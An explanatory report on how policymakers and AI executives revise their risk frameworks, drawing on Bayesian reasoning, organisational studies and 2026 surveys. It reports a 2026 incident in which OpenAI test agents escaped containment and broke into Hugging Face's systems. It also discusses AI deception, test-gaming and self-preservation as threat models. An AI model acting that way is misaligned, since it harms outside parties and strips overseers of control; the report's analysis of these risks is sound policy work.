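# Can policymakers and technology executives update their frameworks for advanced AI risk?

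## What it means to update a framework for AI risk

People who govern or build artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge dangers that mostly have not happened yet, in a technology that changes from year to year. A framework is the set of assumptions and rules that a person or organisation uses to judge a risk and decide what to do about it. An assumption might be "AI systems only do what their users tell them to", and a rule might be "We test every new model for dangerous abilities before we sell it". An update is a change to a belief, public position or rule in response to new evidence. This report focuses on policymakers (legislators, officials, advisers and legislative staff) and technology executives (the senior leaders of companies that build AI). Some of those executives run frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

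The European Union revised part of its framework while it was still writing the AI Act, and the revision put a new assumption into the law. Boine describes the change in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*. When the European Commission laid the groundwork for the Act in 2020, officials had in mind software that screens job applicants, recognises faces or flags benefit fraud, because a run of scandals had involved such software. They drafted rules for particular uses. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could be used for almost anything, and the draft had no category for it. Negotiators had little time and little evidence of harm from general-purpose systems. They took advice from researchers who believed that a model's abilities, and therefore its dangers, grow predictably with the computing power used to train it. The final Act, of 2024, presumes that a general-purpose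 model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Boine objects that companion chatbots, which can harm teenagers who grow attached to them, need far less computing than that and may escape the strictest parts of the law.

Arguments about these frameworks use some loosely defined terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Boine's definition is stricter and requires AI to match people at all cognitive tasks. Surveys use still other definitions, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without its definition. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps without a person approving each one) does something nobody asked for and an engineer shuts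 it down a minute later, that is not loss of control, because people could readily stop it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or societal collapse. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, a September 2026 New York Times report, Sanger and Volz list some of the ways people in the industry fear this could happen, including deadly pathogens, access to nuclear command systems and unstoppable cyberattacks. A malicious person could use an obedient AI system for any of these, and an AI system that escapes control might do only minor damage. A legislator can therefore worry a lot about catastrophe and very little about loss of control, or the reverse.

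### Belief, position and rule

A private belief is what a person thinks is true, and how confidently. A public position is what the person says, signs or votes for. A binding rule is a law, regulation or company policy that people must follow until someone with the authority to do so changes it. Outsiders can see positions and rules directly, but they must infer beliefs from sources such as anonymous surveys or what people admit after leaving a job.

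An update that starts with an event in the world and ends in a rule can fail at any of four points.

1. The evidence does not arrive. A company may keep a test result to itself, or fail to notice that anything has gone wrong. Evidence can also come too late to be of use. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, included two questions to put to anyone who proposes a policy: what evidence would change your mind about this risk, and do you expect to see it before the chance to act has passed? A person whose honest answer to the former is "a disaster" has a problem with the latter.

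2. The evidence arrives and belief does not move. The official never reads the report, or distrusts whoever wrote it, or reads it closely and finds nothing in it that conflicts with what he already thought. Only some of these are mistakes, as the arithmetic below makes clear.

3. Belief moves and the public position does not. According to former officials who spoke to Sanger and Volz, some people in the Trump administration saw a need to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross the president, who had just told a reporter that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," said Michael Garcia, who until June 2026 was associate chief of policy at the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

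4. The position moves and the rule does not. Garcia also said that he had seen technology executives telephone the president to object to a possible new policy, and that the policy then changed or died. Nobody even has to object. Institutional inertia, the tendency of an organisation's rules and routines to stay the same after its members' beliefs have changed, can have the same result.

Garcia is one former official describing one administration, so his account can't show how often these things happen. It does show why the four points need separate remedies. A better briefing might help a senator who has never heard of an incident, but it won't help an official who already understands the incident and is afraid of his boss.

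Changes also do not always happen in this order, so a new law is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind. A candidate can adopt a position because it polls well, without any change of belief, and an agency can inherit a strict rule from predecessors whose views its current staff do not share.

### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of a correct update. It is easiest to use with odds:

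> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a legislator gives a 5% probability to the claim that developers will lose control of deployed AI agents. Her odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. She then reads a report of an incident in which agents did something their developer had forbidden. She judges such a report six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying her odds by six gives 6 to 19, so her probability rises from 5% to 6 ÷ (6 + 19), or 24%.

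Her colleague also starts at 5% and reads the same report. He thinks such incidents are ordinary software faults, which will occur at the same rate whether or not developers will lose control of anything. His likelihood ratio is 1, so he stays at 5%.

The two agree on the starting probability and the facts, and neither has made a reasoning error. They disagree only about the ratio, because their frameworks contain different assumptions about AI agents. Those assumptions determined how much each would update before either saw the report.

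This does not make both of them right. A likelihood ratio is a claim about the world, so people can dispute it with evidence, such as how often well-understood software without AI fails in the same way. Under the colleague's ratio, a hundred more such incidents would also leave his estimate at exactly 5%. To be open to persuasion, he has to name some other observation that he would expect to see more often if the claim were true than if it were false. The Federation of American Scientists is in effect requesting that observation when it asks what would change your mind.

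Much the same disagreement arose in real life in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis for alignment, the work of making AI systems' aims match what people intend, while security practitioners saw basic security failures. Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between the two camps and say that new evidence has changed some of their own views. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes a position close to the sceptical colleague's. It argues that calling the agents "rogue" is wrong and draws attention away from decisions that OpenAI's managers made.

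A reader who agrees with Nguyen and colleagues may still update a great deal about something else. For example, he might keep his estimate of the probability of loss of control at 5% but sharply raise his estimate that AI companies run careless tests, and so come to support strict rules on testing. Asking him only about loss of control would miss this change.

A larger update can also be a worse one. Suppose the legislator's ratio of six was too high, and a careful look at past incidents would have supported 1.5. Then she should have ended at about 7%. By going to 24%, she landed further from the right answer than her colleague, who didn't move at all. Double counting can also make an update too large. If she reads a company's disclosure, then reads a newspaper story about it and treats the story as a second independent incident with the same ratio of six, she goes from 24% to 65% even though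 the story gave her no new evidence.

It can be hard to tell overreaction from foresight even years later. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Boine, the investor Kai-Fu Lee thinks the matches affected the plan's timing and ambition, but she adds that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time and that Canada published one before China did. Anyone who concluded from the matches in 2017 that AI was about to matter a great deal was correct, even though a win at a board game looks like thin evidence about a country's economic or military future.

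### The events of July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, policymakers and executives received much the same evidence within about ten weeks, so the period is a useful test of who updates their framework and how much.

During an internal test of cybersecurity skills, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and, between 11 and 13 July, entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that the breach had not affected its customers' data and promised tighter controls on testing. Kapoor and Narayanan describe further incidents at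 OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival frontier developer, some of which became known only in September.

OpenAI, which was running the test and was best placed to notice the intrusion, thus took six days after it ended to do so. The delay also makes the incident hard to classify. The agents plainly acted outside human direction, but it is harder to say whether people could readily have stopped them, since OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop.

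By 28 July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy carries 1,171 names, and the count kept rising. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", leaving open when to use those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both told CNN that they supported the idea. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented the letter as a call to slow down, as did Sanger and Volz, but its request was narrower.

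The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes comments from people who signed the same statement but held quite different beliefs. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another developer, wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government stepped in. Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Repeated surprises in the same direction usually mean that each update was too small.

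On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. If so, their private beliefs about AI risk had changed more than their public positions.

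This is one person's account, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, dismissed Coxon's warnings as a coordinated media operation. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no stake in talking up the company's value. But he had been there for only four months, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%.

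On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory of the July letter, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a more capable group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

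How much the essay should change a legislator's view again depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is how much more likely Amodei would be to write it if the danger were real than if it were not. Amodei acknowledged that critics had long accused his company of hype and of seeking regulation that suited it. A legislator who believes those critics will set the ratio close to 1.

Amodei proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, which Anthropic committed to at once. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, some of which would need government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. The last two steps were for others to take up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps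 that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. By then Amodei had made his public position about as plain as an executive can, but it was still up to legislators to turn the principles into binding rules.

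## How assumptions about the technology shape judgements of its risk

For more than thirty years, people who study organisations have examined assumptions like the ones that divided the legislator and her colleague. Orlikowski and Gash (1993), in *Technological Frames*, defined a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand a technology in their organisation. It covers what they think the technology is, why they think the organisation has it, and how they expect to use it day to day. Colleagues who work closely together tend to share a frame, and they rarely examine it when they act on it.

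The main example is a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees, called Alpha in the paper. The firm bought thousands of copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages, discussions and databases, and one of the researchers followed its introduction in a large office from February to June 1991. The chief information officer had decided within an hour of trying Notes that it was revolutionary. He skipped the usual pilot, kept training to a minimum and assumed that consultants would work out what to do with the program once enough of them had it. He talked about transforming how the firm served clients, but when the researcher asked how he measured success, he cited the numbers of users, servers and databases. The consultants, who had played no part in the purchase, understood the program differently, which made its introduction harder than the firm had anticipated.

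Orlikowski and Gash studied one office for only five months, which is too short to show how frames change over the years. But they cite other research suggesting that people settle on an interpretation soon after a technology arrives and find it hard to revise later. The European officials who began work on the AI Act with job-screening software in mind were in roughly that position when ChatGPT appeared.

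Frames are useful because nobody can act in an ambiguous situation without some assumptions, but they also filter what people notice. Orlikowski and Gash mention Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators whose executives were so sure of their product that they did not acknowledge the threat from electronic calculators until the company was close to failing.

Polaroid is a stranger case because its managers saw digital imaging coming and funded research on it. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied how the company, the market leader in instant photography, responded to the technology. Digital imaging took more than 40% of Polaroid's research spending by 1989 and 66% by 1996, according to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of lecture slides that draws on their study. In 1993, the company's communications director expected photography to shrink from 95% of the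 business to little more than half within a decade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*.

By then Polaroid's engineers had a working prototype of a digital camera for consumers, arguably the first of its kind. *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives Gavetti's account of what happened next. Polaroid had always sold its cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film, and senior managers believed that this was how photography made money. Because digital cameras use no film, the managers moved the engineers to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid did not release a digital camera until 1996, and it declared bankruptcy in 2001. The managers had accepted that photography was going digital but still assumed that the profit was in film, and that assumption determined what the company sold. A large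 research budget is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed its plans, and this applies equally to an AI developer's spending on safety research.

A company's bankruptcy does not show that its managers failed to update. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) examined half a century of documents from Kodak, Polaroid's larger rival, and found limited evidence of inertia. From the 1980s Kodak set up separate digital businesses, incubated start-ups and bought firms with promising imaging technology, but it still went bankrupt. The evidence that Polaroid's managers failed to update is what they said about film and what they did with the prototype, and nobody knows whether a different decision would have saved the company.

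### A survey of AI experts' assumptions

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the assumptions behind experts' disagreement about AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship where he was working. About 10% answered, giving 111 respondents. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, so the averages for safety researchers come from at most about ten people.

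Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had distilled the statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard arguments about existential risk. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

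| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
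| 5. Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

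People who agreed with statement 4 were more likely to agree with statements 5 and 6, and to want AGI soon. This cluster of answers is the tool view, the belief that advanced AI will remain an instrument without aims of its own. People who agreed with statement 7 tended to agree with statement 9, a cluster Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent". It is a strong version of the agent view, the belief that advanced AI may come to pursue aims of its own.

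The clusters are patterns in the answers, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. If the same people answered statements 5 and 9, at least a fifth of them thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, which is a reasonable combination of views.

Belief in the off switch also went with wanting AGI. People who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Confidence in the off switch may make people keener on AGI, or people who are already keen may want to believe in the off switch.

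Field also asked how well respondents knew some terms from AI safety. *Scalable oversight* means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than their overseers. For example, a reviewer who can't follow the code a system writes needs some other way to check it. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, because a system usually can't achieve its goal if it is shut off. The paper's abstract states that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

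Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Among those who knew instrumental convergence better, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The groups behind these gaps are small. Only 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who agreed were about four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

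Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. His figures fit this, but they would also fit the reverse, since people who already fear advanced AI have more reason to read about how to control it. A person's job could explain both familiarity and concern. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. Mixing ten of them with a hundred other people would produce a correlation even if familiarity did not affect anyone's opinion.

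The survey also included something closer to a test of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and compared their ratings before and after. Three of the readings were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The other was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If knowledge causes concern, the warnings should have raised concern more than the article did. Opinions shifted only slightly, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings. He takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 for each, and the readings took less than five minutes. An experiment of that size would detect only a large effect.

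### Four rival assumptions

Field's two clusters leave out much of the political argument. An official may have no opinion on whether AI will ever have aims and still be certain that China must not develop advanced AI first. Debates about AI policy rest mostly on four assumptions, and some people hold more than one.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who took a middle position on the July 2026 incidents, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is like other technologies. A new method changes society only after people have turned it into products and reorganised their work around them. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, notes that buying more chips does not speed this up. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades. If so, people will have time to notice harms and respond, and control will stay mostly with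 people and organisations. He and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb damage and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse. They have also tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. This seems logically right, because how fast a technology spreads and how easily people can control it are separate questions. The Hugging Face breach, for example, did not depend on AI spreading through the economy.

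**AI may become an autonomous agent.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, warns of human extinction from AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sets out MIRI's reasoning. Developers work hard to build systems that pursue goals because such systems are commercially useful. A capable enough system will seek control and resources because these help with almost any goal. People then become an obstacle, and the system needs no malice to harm them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues from existing systems, and is quoted in Prospect as claiming that AI developers are already catching their systems in what look like deliberate lies.

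It is questionable whether a system that pursues a goal will also resist correction. A chess program pursues a win without preventing anyone from closing its window. MIRI's supporters can answer that a chess program has no information about the window, whereas a system that plans around obstacles in the real world may well have information about its off switch. An off switch also helps only if somebody realises it is time to use it, and nobody at OpenAI did during the Hugging Face breach.

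**AI is a race between states.** On this view, the main question is who will have the technology. The best argument for it is that one country's restraint does not remove a danger if a rival carries on. *AI is Not Normal Technology* combines this with something like the agent view, arguing that because AI is not normal, the United States must keep control of its direction and must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. President Trump's 2025 order on AI called on the country to act decisively to keep its global lead. The idea predates the order, as Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found it in 187 of 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019.

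Chatham House, a London policy institute, published a paper on four assumptions that it thought governments repeated without enough evidence: that AI is "intelligent", that more data makes better AI, that engineers can build ethics into a system, and that countries are in an AI race. It objected to the last because a country in a hurry may adopt AI in ways that do not serve its own people. This is a good objection to careless adoption, but it does not address the fear of a rival's weapons.

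The paper also shows how quickly such corrections become outdated. Chatham House rejected the idea that AI is intelligent, arguing that it could only imitate limited facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks. The institute held the expert roundtable for the paper in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. To its credit, the paper warns that any assumption can turn into dogma if people stop challenging it.

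**AI is a present source of injustice.** The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants the communities that technology affects to help decide what researchers build, and it treats refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice. The best argument for this view is that people can already document biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid labour. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, adds that talk of AGI hides the companies behind the machines and encourages people to trust brittle systems with jobs they can't do. He also called the machine "hopelessly stupid", which is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face breach nine months later, but his point about companies does not depend on that description.

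Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos from MIRI, DAIR and the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards almost any limit on technology as a threat to human progress. For each manifesto, they examined what future the writer imagines, whose interests and values come first, what role science has, and how much people can still change. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets and DAIR wants community control, but all three describe a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt their remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that this certainty narrows the options governments consider. They see the same certainty in laws, such as a 2023 US order that used a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and so treated more computing as more dangerous.

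Three manifestos are a small sample, and people who write manifestos are more certain than most. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that their study does not trace how ideas in a manifesto become law. They recommend that governments learn from observed results and revise their rules accordingly. MIRI would object that nobody can learn from an extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and that nuclear regulators also learned from accidents and near misses. They leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds, although MIRI's objection depends on the answer.

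### How many organisations will be able to build it?

A more mundane assumption, about how many actors will be able to develop frontier AI, affects the other four. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked its members and a network of partner institutes to predict that number for 2035 on a slider from 0 (two or three actors) to 100 (dozens). Of the 362 responses reported in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 46% were on the concentrated side and 54% on the diffuse side, with only 10% between 40 and 60. Respondents also reported low confidence in their predictions, which is odd because one might expect unsure people to stay near the middle.

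Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think that respondents who expect AI to be concentrated and those who expect it to diffuse disagree about cost. The first group expects better models to keep needing more computing power and data, which only a few can afford. The second expects breakthroughs that make frontier models small and cheap. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it, and respondents may just have had different ideas of what counts as diffusion. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The sample was 84% North American, and only 39% of respondents rated their own knowledge of AI at four or five out of five.

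CFR also asked what would change these estimates. More than 65% of respondents said that a major open-source release of a frontier model would shift their estimates towards diffusion, and more than 60% said that a serious accident would shift them towards concentration.

### Mandatory testing before release

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that requires outside evaluators to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities and lets a regulator block the release of any model that fails. None of the people and organisations above has taken a position on this exact bill, so one has to infer their views from their arguments.

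Narayanan and Kapoor would probably support the tests, because tests produce information and they want governments to reduce uncertainty. The power to block a release is harder to reconcile with their view. On Jotwell's reading, they think laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature because such laws would aim at the wrong targets. If harm depends mostly on how people use a model, a regulator may do more good by helping hospitals and power companies withstand attacks.

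Someone with the agent view would want the tests but object that they come too late, since the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well until the test is over. They would therefore ask for controls on training and on the developer's own use of its models. MIRI would go further and ask for a way to halt development altogether.

Someone who believes the United States is in an AI race with China would first want to know how many weeks the tests take, because a bill that slows American companies but not Chinese ones appears to help China. The same person might accept quick, secret tests by a security agency, since they would want to keep a model that can break into power grids away from a rival. An agreement that bound both countries would remove much of the objection. The experts in CFR's survey saw a deal between the United States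 and China as the most likely route to a binding international agreement, though CFR calls the prospect dim.

Salvaggio would presumably support the principle that a manufacturer must show its product to be safe. He compares AI with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and whose story led to changes in how companies built cars. He complains that software companies leave users to decide whether a product is safe enough. But from this point of view, the bill tests for the wrong things, because a model could pass every test for bioweapons and hacking and still wrongly cut off somebody's benefits. DAIR would want the people at risk to help design the tests, and "don't build it" to be a possible result.

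Whether the bill could work at all depends on how many organisations can build frontier models, the question that divided CFR's respondents. A regulator can monitor three companies, but if dozens of organisations around the world can build such models, some will be out of its reach, and users may respond to a blocked release in one country by getting a similar model from another.

Enough legislators might still vote for the bill, each for a different reason, and then disagree about the first result. If the first model passes every test, four legislators could read the same report and find no reason in it to update their views. One who thinks AI is a normal technology would see what he expected. One who holds the agent view would suspect that the model recognised the test. One who worries about China would ask what the delay was for, and one who worries about injustice would point out that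 nobody tested for discrimination.

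## How the views of policymakers, executives and AI experts compare

Since late 2025, several organisations have asked officials, business leaders and AI researchers what they expect from AI. It is hard to measure how far officials' views are from those of the experts, because the pollsters asked about different events over different periods.

### National security practitioners and policy professionals

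*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these surveys, run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 national security practitioners answered more than 70 questions. Of these, 87% worked, or had worked, for the US government, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. Only 17% of those with government experience had worked in or for Congress, so the survey is weak evidence about legislators.

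IST invited 350 people, found through its own networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered each $150 to complete the survey. It warns that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important. That seems likely, since 85% of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs.

IST defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. 63% of respondents expected such a system by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median respondent expected AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains by 2038, although 20 respondents said this would never happen.

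IST asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

Respondents gave much lower probabilities for catastrophe, which IST defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Only 26% put the probability at 10% or more, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore think that people could lose control of AI without millions dying.

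IST also asked what level of catastrophic risk society should tolerate for the wealth and power that come from leading in AI. Its most quoted finding is that 61% of the people who gave concrete answers for both the risk and their limit put the risk at or above that limit. That is 34 of 56 people, less than a third of the full sample. Respondents chose from ranges of probability, and nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so it is unclear whether they think the risk exceeds their limit. The other 25, or 45% of the 56, chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Many people declined to set a limit, and 24% of those who answered that question said they were too uncertain.

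These worries did not lead to a common view on policy. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Respondents agreed more on specific rules, with 96% saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the announcement of the results by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that 93% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory regulation. IST remarks that this private agreement has not led to broad public calls for regulation. If so, this is an example of beliefs changing while public positions stay the same, although IST kept the answers anonymous and so could not compare them with what the same people say in public.

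The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the report includes answers that don't help the case for a ban, such as the low estimates of extinction risk. The choice of questions still matters, because a section on losing control of AI can prompt respondents to think about that risk.

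The survey is a useful baseline because respondents could not have taken the Hugging Face breach into account. The breach took place during the survey's last week, although Tkeshelashvili said that the summer's incidents happened after the survey closed. OpenAI disclosed the breach six days after the closing date. If IST surveys the same people again, it can measure how much the breach changed their views.

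In January 2026, the American polling firm Povaddo (2026) surveyed a broader group of 151 people in the United States and 150 in the European Union whose daily work involves shaping, influencing or analysing public policy. This definition includes advocates and analysts as well as lawmakers and their staff. In the United States, 41% said that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, compared with 29% in the European Union, and 92% of US respondents supported stronger regulation, compared with 70% of EU respondents.

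The 12-point gap may be due to chance. It is barely larger than the margin of error, which would be about 11 points even if Povaddo had picked its respondents at random rather than from its own panel. If the gap is real, Povaddo suggests that Europeans may be calmer because they already have the AI Act. "Existential threat" is also vague, so someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction this century could reasonably answer yes or no. Povaddo paid for the survey itself and sells the full results for $500, which gives it a reason to lead with a striking number.

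### What AI experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 international experts went through three rounds covering 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to AI-enabled weapons. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm of various sizes by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

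The expert panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed people would take pragmatic precautions.

These probabilities are very high for a five-year period. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks are far from independent, since some, such as a race between developers, would do much of their harm through other risks on the list. Even so, each figure is best read alongside the same panel's other 23 estimates.

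The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, got lower estimates for a much worse event. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

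The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave it 70%. The general public gave it 35%. Experts put the chance by 2031 at 25% or less.

That last answer is hard to reconcile with the MIT study. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave about the same probability, over about the same period, to a catastrophe from a single kind of risk, with a threshold of a million deaths rather than 50. Part of the explanation may be that their definition includes intangible harms. They also report the mean of the experts' answers, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the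 mean is about 10%.

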